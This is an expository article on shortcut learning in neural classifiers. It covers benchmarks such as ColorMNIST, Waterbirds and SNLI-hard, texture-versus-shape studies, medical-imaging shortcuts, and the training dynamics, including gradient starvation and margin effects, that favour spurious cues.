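# Shortcut learning in classifiers, and the adversarial and noise-based regularisers used against it

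## What a shortcut is and how one is detected

In the early twentieth century, a German horse named Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to the questioner's posture, which changed as the taps reached the right number. Hans answered 50 of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not.

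A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed set of classes. It learns from examples already marked with the correct class, or label. A *cue* is a feature that predicts the label in those training examples but is not what the designer wants the classifier to use. The *intended signal* is the set of features that determine the label in every setting where the classifier should work. In photographs of cows, the grass is a cue and the animal is the intended signal. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that relies on a cue and so fails when the cue no longer predicts the label, as when a cow stands on a beach. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, collected such failures from image recognition, language processing and other fields, and argued that they are symptoms of one problem. Other papers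 study the same problem under the names spurious correlation, simplicity bias and the Clever Hans effect, which *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) brings together.

The classifiers in question are mostly neural networks. A network's encoder turns the input into a vector of numbers, the *representation*, and a final classifier, often a single layer, turns the representation into a prediction. *Ordinary training* adjusts the network's weights to minimise the average loss on the training set:

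(1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here N is the number of training examples, f(xᵢ) is the network's output on example i, yᵢ is that example's label, and ℓ is the loss, which grows as the output moves away from the label. Training with this formula is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The formula ignores which features produced an output, so a rule based on grass scores as well as a rule based on cows if both give the same answers. A *regulariser* is an addition to ordinary training that makes some rules harder to learn or more heavily penalised than others. It may be a penalty on the weights, random noise in the inputs or the representation, or a second network trained against the first. To work against a shortcut, it has to reduce the classifier's dependence on the cue more than it damages the intended signal.

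### Many rules fit the same data

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules by which tests they pass. Most conceivable rules fail on the training data. Some fit the training data but fail on new examples drawn in the same way, which is overfitting. Many others pass both tests but fail when the data change systematically. These are shortcuts, and only the intended rule passes all three tests.

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives a toy example in which a network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and moons are always at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. A small fully connected network learned location. It did well on new images with the same layout but no better than chance when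 the shapes appeared elsewhere. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position, could not have learned this shortcut, so a network's design favours some rules over others.

The training images don't show whether shape or location is the right answer. *Shortcuts*, The Gradient's plain-language account of the same work, points out that both are valid solutions and that the preference for shape is a human one. A purely statistical definition has the same problem. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, counts an attribute a as spuriously correlated with a label y when P(Y = y | A = a) differs from P(Y = y), meaning that knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label. Both a star's five points and its position meet this condition. Statistics can identify candidate shortcuts, but somebody has to decide which attributes the classifier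 ought to use. *UNMASK* also separates the attributes that correlate with the label in the data from the smaller set that a trained model relies on, since finding a correlation does not show that the model uses it.

### A worked example: ColorMNIST

ColorMNIST makes these ideas exact because its builders set the strength of both the cue and the intended signal. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced the dataset, which is built from MNIST, a standard collection of grey images of handwritten digits. The version below has a single training set and is the one used in *Shortcut Invariance* (Pal, Varshney and Rai, 2025).

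Digits 0 to 4 get the label 0 and digits 5 to 9 get the label 1. The builders then flip each label with probability 0.25, so even a classifier that identifies every digit correctly predicts the label only 75% of the time. They colour the image green if the final label is 0 and red if it is 1, but swap the colour with probability 0.1. Colour therefore agrees with the final label in 90% of training images. In the changed test set, they raise the probability of a swap to 0.9, so colour agrees with the label in only 10% of images. The digits and the label noise stay the same.

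A rule that uses only colour scores 90% on new images made like the training set (its *in-distribution accuracy*) and 10% on the changed set (its *out-of-distribution accuracy*). A rule that uses only shape scores 75% on both. Anyone who looks at in-distribution accuracy alone will pick the colour rule. Adding shape to that rule does not improve its in-distribution accuracy. Shape and colour indicate different labels in 30% of the training images, and colour is right in three quarters of those (0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 of all images, against 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 for shape), so the most accurate guess always follows the colour.

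The *conflicting examples* are the 10% of training images whose colour points to the wrong label. The colour rule makes mistakes only on these images, so they are the only evidence against it in the training set. To measure performance on them, *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) divides a dataset into groups, one for each combination of label and cue. ColorMNIST has four: label 0 in green, label 0 in red, label 1 in green and label 1 in red. *Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy in any group. It is 0% for the colour rule, which gets every green 1 and every red 0 wrong, and 75% for the shape rule.

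Group accuracies and out-of-distribution accuracy are closely related. Let q be the share of images in which colour agrees with the label, a the accuracy on those images, and b the accuracy on the conflicting ones. Overall accuracy is then

q·a + (1 − q)·b

and moving from the training distribution to the changed test set alters only q. The relation also works backwards. With ordinary training, Pal and colleagues measured 83.2% in distribution and 27.3% out of distribution. Solving the two equations gives a ≈ 90% and b ≈ 20%. The network is not a pure colour detector, but it is right on only about a fifth of the conflicting images, where a network that ignored colour could reach 75%.

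| Rule | In-distribution accuracy | Out-of-distribution accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Shape only | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Network after ordinary training (Pal and colleagues) | 83.2% | 27.3% | at most about 20% (calculated) |

The strength of the cue greatly affects how far scores fall out of distribution. When colour agreed with the label in 70% of training images, making it a slightly worse guide than shape, Pal and colleagues measured scores of 73.8% in distribution and 66.7% out of distribution. When colour agreed with the label in every training image, the scores were 100% and 0%.

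The original experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization* used two training sets, in which colour agreed with the label in 80% and 90% of images, and the same reversed test set. Ordinary training scored 87.4% on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set. A network given the same images in grey scored 73.5% and 73.0%, close to the ceiling of 75%. The difficulty of learning the digits therefore does not explain why the network given colour images failed on the test set.

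### Detecting a shortcut, and the test sets in use

A high in-distribution score cannot show whether a model is "right for the wrong reasons", as *ShortcutProbe* (2025) puts it. The usual way to check is to test the model on data where the shortcut cue no longer correlates with the label. Geirhos and colleagues want such a test to differ clearly from the training data and to have a well-defined intended solution, which rules out asking a photo classifier to label white noise. They also want the test to be hard for most current models, so tests need replacing as models improve.

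When the cue is known and labelled, worst-group accuracy can be used to detect a shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds, with 95% of waterbirds over water and 95% of landbirds over land. Of its 4,795 training images, 56 show a waterbird on land. Their second image task uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The classifier has to tell blond hair from dark, and the cue is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Networks trained in the ordinary way had an average test accuracy of 97.3% on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA, but their worst-group test accuracy was 60.0% and 41.1%. On the training images, the same networks classified at least 99.9% of the worst group correctly. A network can apparently memorise a few conflicting examples and still use the cue for everything else,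 so worst-group accuracy has to be measured on images it has not seen.

Another check is to remove the intended signal and measure how much accuracy remains. This check suits the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a set of 570,152 sentence pairs that Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. Crowd workers read a photograph's caption (the premise) and wrote three sentences (the hypotheses): one definitely true of the photograph, one possibly true and one definitely false. The classifier has to tell which relation holds between a premise and a hypothesis, so the hypothesis alone should not reveal the answer. But in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on only the hypotheses, and it got 67.0% of the test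 set right, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. The workers had left cues in the hypotheses, such as negation in the false ones.

SNLI-hard consists of the test pairs that this hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. The classifier's success proves that the cues exist, but not that other models use them. The evidence for that is the difference in accuracy between the two parts of the test set. Gururangan and colleagues retrained three full models, and the best scored 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. SNLI-hard may still contain cues of its own. For example, removing the contradictions that contain "no" makes the word a sign of the other two labels.

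The problem persists when a language model writes the sentences. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers trained on SNLI did better on hypotheses written by OpenAI's GPT-4 than on SNLI's own. A simple word-based model scored 82% on GPT-4's hypotheses and 64% on SNLI's, while the neural language model BERT scored 88% and 72%.

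In visual question answering, a model answers a question about a picture, but it can often get the answer from the question's wording alone. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) introduced VQA-CP, which re-sorts two existing datasets so that the common answers to each type of question differ between training and testing. In the first version, "tennis" is the most frequent answer to "what sport" questions in training, and "skiing" is the most frequent in testing. Always giving the most popular training answer for the question type scored 35.1% on the original split and 8.4% on the new one.

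Other test sets change the source of the data without isolating a particular cue. *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017) introduced PACS, which has 9,991 images of seven kinds of object in four styles (photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches). The classifier trains on three styles and is tested on the fourth. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with realistic shifts, includes a version of Camelyon17 in which the classifier predicts whether a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains tumour. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), this version has 302,436 training patches from three hospitals and 85,054 test patches from another. Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently, and the classifier can use those differences instead of the tumour itself.

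A drop in accuracy on tests like these is weaker evidence of a shortcut than a drop on ColorMNIST, where the shape rule is 75% accurate on either set. In *WILDS*, ordinary training on Camelyon17 scored 93.2% on held-out patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% on the new hospital, but the new hospital's slides might be harder to read. *WILDS* recommends comparing the model with one trained partly on data from the new source, using the same test images for both, and did so for several of its other datasets. The baseline also varies between runs and between papers. The 70.3% has a standard deviation of 6.4 points across repeated runs, and Pal and colleagues, who describe their test as covering two unseen hospitals, report 81.6% for ordinary training. A method's score on Camelyon17 is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline from the same experiment.

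All these tests require someone to guess the cue in advance, or at least the kind of change that would expose it. Some recent methods try to avoid this requirement. *ShortcutProbe* looks for features shared by examples from different classes that a model assigns to the same class. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes a pipeline that turns explanations of a model's decisions into named concepts. Its developers planted five cues in training data, and the models learned four of them as shortcuts. The pipeline clearly named three of the four, described the last, a wind noise, only as a continuous sound, and reported no shortcuts in models that had none. The developers could check each result because they had planted the cues, but such checks are seldom possible with datasets collected in the ordinary way.

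## Evidence that classifiers use superficial statistics, and what it costs

ColorMNIST shows that a network can learn a planted shortcut, but not whether networks trained on ordinary photographs, sentences and medical scans also learn shortcuts. In *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, Jo and Bengio (2017) asked why convolutional networks classify new photographs very accurately yet fail after alterations that a person would hardly notice. They suggested that training and test photographs share *superficial statistics*, low-level regularities such as texture, colour or (in text) word frequency that correlate with the label without carrying its meaning. A network could use these to classify the test photographs accurately without learning much about the objects.

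To test this, Jo and Bengio needed images that people would still recognise but whose superficial statistics had changed. They used the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves, in which low frequencies carry the broad forms and high frequencies the fine detail. They made two altered versions of each dataset. For one, they kept only the lower frequencies. For the other, they deleted each frequency with probability 0.1, using the same random choice for every image. They trained each network on one version, original or altered, and tested it on all three. The table gives the errors of a 200-layer network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object.

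| Training images | Error on unfiltered images | Error on low-frequency images | Error on randomly filtered images | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% | 18.2 points |
| Low-frequency | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% | 10.7 points |
| Randomly filtered | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% | 28.3 points |
| All three versions | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% | 1.9 points |

A network trained on low-frequency images makes only 7.1% errors on them, so they must still contain nearly everything the task requires. Lost information therefore explains little of the 23.4% error that the network trained on unfiltered images makes on them. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the largest gap was smaller, at 7.9 points. Depth made little difference, and a 92-layer network trained on unfiltered CIFAR-10 images still had a gap of 20.2 points. Training on all three versions of the images nearly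 closed the gap, but Jo and Bengio doubted that this had taught the networks anything about objects and thought that some other alteration might open a new gap.

They judged by eye that the filtered images were recognisable and did not test this with people. The filters also leave visible artefacts, so the experiment does not show whether the deleted frequencies or the artefacts caused the networks' errors.

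### Texture against shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether classifiers rely more on texture or shape. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images in 16 categories whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They used only objects and textures that all four networks in the study classified correctly when shown separately. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then picked a category. Of their answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% matched the shape. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, and ranged from 17.2% to 42.9% for the other three networks.

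These networks had learned from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, and a classifier can score well on ImageNet without using overall shape. A network restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels put the right class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of the photographs. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. The patch network scored only 10.0% when trained and tested on these images. A ResNet-50 trained on the original photographs scored 92.9% on originals and 16.4% on repainted images. The same architecture can learn to use shape, however. When trained on the repainted images, it scored 79.0% on them and 82.6% on the originals, and it classified by shape rather than texture in 81% of cases.

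Training on repainted images alone lowered top-1 accuracy on the original photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both kinds of image and then continuing on the originals avoided this loss, reaching 76.7%, and also raised the score on a separate object-detection task from 70.7 to 75.1.

Later work disputes what the conflict images measure. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the texture sources contain shapes (a "bottle texture" is a picture of many bottles), and that the texture covers the background as well as the object. They add that people answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tested the background objection on 86 networks. Removing the texture outside the object raised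 the shape scores substantially, even though the objects' outlines had not changed.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that the score is flawed because it is a ratio. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The usual procedure also restricts the answers to a few categories. When Kim and colleagues allowed every ImageNet class, convolutional networks on average named the shape in only 4% of conflict images and the texture in 21%. People also found the textures hard to identify, and their agreement was only 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

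Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one kind of information at a time instead of putting shape and texture in conflict. They disrupted shape by cutting each image into a grid and shuffling the pieces, and reduced texture by smoothing the surfaces while keeping the edges. The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each observer kept. CLIP is a model trained to match images with their captions. The version here is a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and relates every patch to every other.

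| Observer | Shuffled in a 3×3 grid | Shuffled in a 6×6 grid | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

A classifier that relied on texture alone should still recognise shuffled images, since each piece keeps its texture. The older ResNet-50 lost almost three quarters of its accuracy when images were shuffled in the finer grid, and Burgert and colleagues conclude that it depends mainly on local shape, such as the outline of a part. However, shuffling adds artificial edges between the pieces, which may account for some of the loss, and smoothing leaves some texture behind. The same architecture did much better with a modern training recipe, so the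 architecture doesn't make this weakness inevitable. In further tests, classifiers of medical images depended more on colour, and classifiers of satellite and aerial images depended more on texture.

Kim and colleagues showed networks shape or texture alone, in 6,000 images that people identified reliably. ResNet-50's preference for texture fell from 0.77 on the conflict images to 0.49 on these, which is no preference. This contradicts the original result less directly than it seems to, because the new images test what a network can recognise from shape or texture alone, while the conflict images test which it follows when the two disagree. Older convolutional networks often follow texture in a conflict, but the evidence that they depend on it in ordinary photographs is weak.

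Larger models rely more on shape by either measure. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports that one version of ViT-22B classified the conflict images by shape in 87% of cases, the highest figure for any vision model at the time. Kim and colleagues found a preference for shape in every model they tested from two large pretrained families, OpenCLIP and DINOv2.

### Text and questions with half the input missing

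In language tasks, researchers can delete the part of the input that ought to determine the answer. Researchers built several hypothesis-only classifiers at about the same time, including the one described earlier. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) gave only the hypotheses to a neural model designed for sentence pairs. It scored 69.0% on SNLI, about twice the score for always choosing the most common label.

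They repeated the test on nine other datasets, and the hypothesis-only model did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten. On one of these, which other researchers had converted automatically from an existing collection, it scored 86.6%, compared with 80.6% for the best published system. The largest relative gains came on SNLI and its more varied successor MultiNLI, the two datasets whose hypotheses crowd workers had written from scratch. Poliak and colleagues concede that some of this success could be legitimate, because a reader with general knowledge can also tell that certain statements are unlikely to be true. They object to regularities unrelated to such knowledge.

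Gururangan and colleagues traced several of these regularities to the way the workers wrote. The instructions for SNLI gave an example in which two dogs run through a field, and the true hypothesis was that there were animals outdoors. "Animal" and "outdoors" became signs of a true hypothesis. "Cat" became a sign of a false one, probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs. Length also helped predict the class, since half of the hypotheses with at least twelve words or punctuation marks were "possibly true". Phrases are more predictive than single words. In *HypoNLI* (2020), a hypothesis-only classifier scored 64.4% on SNLI with multi-word patterns and 60.2% with single words.

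On MultiNLI, the best full model that Gururangan and colleagues tested scored 87.6% on the pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier got right, but only 64.1% on the pairs it got wrong. When language models write the hypotheses, different models seem to leave similar cues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* found that hypothesis-only classifiers trained on one language model's sentences did much better on other language models' sentences than on SNLI. If so, mixing hypotheses from several language models would not remove the cues.

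Visual question answering has the same weakness. When nearly all the bananas in a dataset are yellow, a model can answer a question about a banana's colour without the picture, a standard example repeated in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (Bissoto, Valle and Avila, 2020). Gururangan and colleagues cite three studies in which leading systems exploited regularities of this kind. Some of the regularisers described later train the main classifier against a question-only or hypothesis-only model.

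### Medical images and the loss at a new hospital

Bissoto and colleagues applied the same check to photographs of skin lesions, which a network must classify as malignant or benign. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the network ranks a randomly chosen malignant case above a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 50%. In an earlier experiment, networks trained on complete images had reached 86.3%. Networks trained on images with a black box over the lesion, covering at least 70% of the picture, still reached 71.1%. Bissoto and colleagues then replaced everything outside the lesion with an average background, and the AUC for the boxed images fell to 59.8%.

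The surroundings of a lesion therefore contain information about the diagnosis, but the boxed images cannot show that a network uses it when the lesion is visible. Replacing the background of complete images is a better test. It lowered performance by 4.8 points, though some of that drop may reflect the loss of legitimate information, since the skin around a lesion can matter to a doctor.

Bissoto and colleagues also looked for the cues that the diagnostic networks might be using. They labelled thousands of images by hand for seven artefacts, including rulers, ink marks, hair and bubbles in the gel. Each artefact correlated only modestly with the diagnosis. Networks trained to detect the artefacts did so accurately, even with 90% of the image covered. The diagnostic networks may have combined many weak cues, or used differences in equipment that nobody had labelled.

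Chest X-rays give a clearer measure of how much relying on superficial statistics can hurt performance. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on images from two hospital systems. About 34% of the images from one system showed pneumonia, but only about 1% of those from the other did. Predicting pneumonia from the hospital system alone would give an AUC of 86.1% on the combined test set. The network reached 93.1% on that set and 81.5% at a third hospital. Another network, trained to tell the two systems apart, was right more than 99.9% of the time.

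DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined detectors whose positive and negative training images came from different sources. Performance again fell on images from new hospitals. The detectors responded to the lungs, but also to the patient's position and the text markers that technicians place on an X-ray, which is stronger evidence of shortcut learning than the fall in accuracy alone.

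### A cue can be present without affecting the decision

To find out whether a trained network has encoded a cue, researchers can freeze the network and train a simple classifier, often called a probe, to predict the cue from the network's representation. If the probe succeeds, the representation contains information about the cue, but the network's own final classifier may not use it. The network may also fail to use information about the intended signal. Burgert and colleagues cite work showing that the deeper layers of convolutional networks contain information about shape that the networks do not consistently use. To show that a network uses a cue, researchers must change the cue while keeping the correct answer the same, and check whether the prediction changes.

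*UNMASK* automates such interventions for text. A language model receives 5,000 examples from MultiNLI without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any sentence pair. Removing faulty and duplicate patterns cut 625 candidates to 172. The pipeline keeps those associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part, then selects the ten with the highest scores. It checks the conflicting examples for each pattern to see whether the classifier predicts the associated label too often. OpenAI's GPT-4o then rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the right answer, and another language model checks the rewrites. The pipeline measures how far the classifier's probability for the associated label falls.

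BERT used nine of the ten patterns. RoBERTa, which has the same design but longer pretraining on more text, used six. The largest effect came from edits that removed an overlap of more than two words between premise and hypothesis, which lowered the probability of "definitely true" by 15.0 points on average. Removing negation from the hypothesis lowered the probability of "definitely false" by 7.9 points.

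The strongest association in the data was between contradictions and pairs with a word such as "always" in the premise and one such as "never" in the hypothesis. These pairs had ten times the usual odds of being contradictions, yet the test did not confirm the pattern as a shortcut in either model. This supports *UNMASK*'s distinction between correlation and use less strongly than it seems to. The average shift was still 7.4 points, and the pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples to detect a real effect.

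Film reviews make a better control. There the pipeline found words strongly associated with the label, such as "terrible" and "superb", but none of the 13 patterns it could test passed. These words are part of the intended signal. An edit that removes one but preserves the reviewer's opinion has to express that opinion with different words, so the prediction should hardly change.

An audit of 100 accepted edits found that six had not kept the right label. When several patterns occur together, the editor removes all of them, so the measured shift is an upper limit on what any one of them contributes.

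Shortcut learning can harm particular groups of people. CivilComments is a dataset of online comments that a classifier has to label as toxic or harmless. *UNMASK* reports that edits removing the names of ethnic, racial or religious groups lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 52.1 points. BERT's accuracy was 92.6% on average but 59.0% on the worst group, where each group combines a label with an identity mentioned in the comment.

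*UNMASK* also ran its discovery stages on RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models, which score a chatbot's answers for use in training. Each example pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one. In the safety examples, apologetic refusals predicted the preference perfectly. In another part of the benchmark, length and formatting marked the rejected answers. A part that tests precise instruction-following yielded no significant patterns from 95 candidates. The pipeline tested no reward model on the benchmark, so these results show only what a reward model could exploit. Rewarding refusals may also be correct in the safety examples.

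### Do scale and pretraining remove shortcuts?

Scale and pretraining weaken some shortcuts but not others. Apart from the vision models that prefer shape, the best evidence that they help comes from HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which word overlap does not predict the answer. In *UNMASK*'s experiments, BERT scored about 52% on HANS after ordinary training on MultiNLI, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while RoBERTa scored 74.5%. On CivilComments, however, RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy was 55.7%, which is 3.3 points below BERT's. Better pretraining evidently taught RoBERTa something about sentence structure that competes with word overlap, but did not teach it to distinguish mentioning a group from attacking it.

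The results for ViT-22B are similarly mixed. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* tested it on CelebA's "smiling" and "attractive" labels, which both correlate with gender. Larger models had smaller differences in accuracy between men and women, but assigned the labels to men and women at the same unequal rates as smaller models. The unequal rates are weak evidence of a shortcut, since even a perfectly accurate classifier would reproduce the rates in the data. The result does show that size alone cannot correct an imbalance in the labels.

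Classifiers trained on top of a pretrained encoder can also learn shortcuts. The audio classifiers that learned four of five planted cues all used such an encoder. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers*, kept the encoder frozen and trained only a small classifier and the weights that combine the encoder's layers. The worst case was a classifier that learned to recognise the sound of liquid from clips in which a woman was also speaking. Its score, the average of the share of liquid clips it recognised and the share of other clips it rejected, fell from 0.847 to 0.579 when the liquid clips had no speech. The other clips were identical in both tests, so the share of liquid clips it recognised must have dropped by about 54 percentage points.

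A classifier trained without the cue scored 0.829 on the speech-free clips, so they were not especially difficult. The fall from 0.889 to 0.713 for birds recorded in wind is harder to interpret, because a classifier trained without wind also did worse on the wind-free clips. This suggests that those clips were harder to begin with.

Newer architectures do not guarantee protection either. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) added a small white square, whose position indicated the class, to images from four datasets, including CIFAR-10. All the networks were almost perfect with the square and much worse without it. Vision transformers lost the most accuracy and convolutional networks the least, the reverse of what the texture experiments might suggest. As with the stars and moons, a convolutional network's design may make position harder to use.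 The networks were small and the cue was perfectly reliable, so the ranking may not carry over to large pretrained models. Reliance on the square also grew with longer training and with a higher learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights).

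## Why training prefers the cue to the intended signal

The data partly explain why training prefers the cue. In ColorMNIST, colour predicts the label better than shape does, so the rule with the lowest training loss follows colour. But the bird always determines the label in Waterbirds, as the hair does in CelebA's hair-colour task, so a network could classify every training image correctly without using the background or the person's gender. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, asked why ordinary training still produces networks that use the cue in such cases. The answer has to involve the training process, including which features gradient descent learns first and how that affects the others.

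### Predictivity and availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish two properties of a feature. *Predictivity* is how often the feature alone gives the right label in the training data. *Availability* is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input, regardless of how well it predicts the label.

To vary the two independently, they built datasets from pairs of hidden numbers, one for the cue and one for the signal, and embedded each pair in an input of 100 numbers. Multiplying a feature by a larger constant made it more available, much as enlarging an object does in a photograph. Passing it through random nonlinear layers, which a network would have to undo, made it less available. They then measured how much more a trained network relied on the cue than the statistically best classifier did, because the best classifier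 also uses the cue somewhat when both features are imperfect.

In experiments by Hermann and colleagues, the intended signal was right 90% of the time. When the cue was equally predictive but more available, an eight-layer network relied more on the cue. With enough amplification, it did so even when the cue was the worse predictor. When the cue was right 85% of the time and amplified 64 times as much as the signal, the bias towards the cue grew as they added layers. In images of a coloured circle and a coloured square, they also found that ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, relied too much on the larger shape, even when the smaller one predicted the label better.

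Hermann and colleagues found similar results on Waterbirds, where they kept the bird 99% predictive of the label and varied how predictive the background was. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on images where the bird and background conflicted fell much further than it would have for the best possible classifier. Enlarging the bird, deleting parts of the background or removing the background's colour all raised accuracy on those images. None of these changes altered how often the background matched the label, so predictivity alone cannot explain the results. Backgrounds usually fill more of a photograph than the object does, which may be why they so often become shortcuts.

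### A worked example

A logistic regression with two features shows why amplitude matters. Let the label y be +1 or −1. The cue has amplitude 3 and is right in 90% of examples, so it equals 3y in those and −3y in the rest. The signal has amplitude 1 and is always right, so it equals y. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get an output f, whose sign is the prediction. The loss is log(1 + e^(−yf)), the two-class form of the cross-entropy loss used to train most classifiers. The product yf is the *margin*, which is positive when the prediction is right and grows with the classifier's confidence.

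For an example with features x, gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to

σ(−yf) · y · x, where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u))

The factor σ(−yf) is near 1 when the classifier is confidently wrong and near 0 when it is confidently right. When both weights are zero, it is ½ for every example. The average of y·x is 3 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 2.4 for the cue and 1 for the signal, so the first gradient is 2.4 times as large for the cue's weight, although the signal is the better predictor. The classifier then multiplies the cue by its new weight, which brings in the cue's amplitude a second time, so the cue contributes 7.2 times as much to the output as the signal does. After one step, the classifier's prediction matches the cue on every example and is wrong wherever the cue and the signal conflict.

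If a feature has amplitude A and predicts the correct label with probability p, its initial contribution is proportional to A²(2p − 1). Tripling the amplitude multiplies this contribution by nine, while raising p from 0.9 to 1 increases it by only 25%.

After ten steps with a step size of 0.1, the cue contributes about 1.5 to the output and the signal about 0.3. The gradient on the signal's weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.2, although every example contains the signal.

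### Gradient starvation

The gradient shrinks because the cue already classifies 90% of the examples correctly. As the classifier becomes more confident about these examples, σ(−yf) approaches zero and they have little further effect on either weight. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, study this effect, which gives their paper its name. They define it by the state of the network at the end of training. Let zⱼ* be the trained network's response to feature j, and sᵢ the strength of feature i in the training data. Feature i starves feature j if

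dzⱼ*/d(sᵢ²) < 0

Pezeshki and colleagues prove that when a network is trained with cross-entropy loss on two weakly coupled features, strengthening the stronger one makes the network respond less to the other. The proof covers networks so wide that their output is nearly a linear function of their weights. Hermann and colleagues object that "strength" in this sense mixes predictivity with availability.

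Pezeshki and colleagues demonstrated the effect by training a network with 500 hidden units to separate two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just fit between the classes. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, a penalty on the weights and a different optimiser did not restore the curve, but spectral decoupling, a penalty on the network's outputs that they derived from their analysis, did.

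Starvation is not always harmful. If the dominant feature also predicts the label in use, ignoring weaker features can prevent overfitting.

In the logistic example, starvation only delays learning of the signal. The conflicting examples keep pushing the cue's weight down and the signal's weight up. The cue's contribution peaks at about 1.8, and after about 100 steps the classifier starts to get the conflicting examples right. With unlimited training, the signal comes to dominate completely. Real networks often fail on conflicting examples however long they train, so the two-feature example must leave out something that contributes to this failure.

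### Memorising the conflicting examples

Training favours the cue when noise is added to the inputs. Puli and colleagues used almost the same set-up, with a cue of amplitude 10 that was right 90% of the time and a signal of amplitude 1 that was always right, plus 298 random numbers unrelated to the label. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples and tested it on data in which the cue was right only 10% of the time. It classified every training example correctly but scored less than 40% on the test. Unfinished training does not explain the low score, because it was still below 50% after 50,000 passes through the data, when the training loss was around 10⁻⁹. On the test examples, the classifier was right about 90% of the time when the cue agreed with the label and about 30% of the time when it did not.

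When a linear classifier can get every training example right, gradient descent approaches the direction of the maximum-margin solution, the smallest set of weights that gives every example a margin of at least 1. If the cue and the signal are the only inputs, this solution puts no weight on the cue, because any such weight lowers the margin of the conflicting examples. The random numbers allow a solution with smaller weights. The cue's amplitude is 10, so a weight of 0.1 on it gives the roughly 900 agreeing examples the margin they need. The classifier can then use the random numbers to fit the other 100 or so individually, which doesn't help on new examples.

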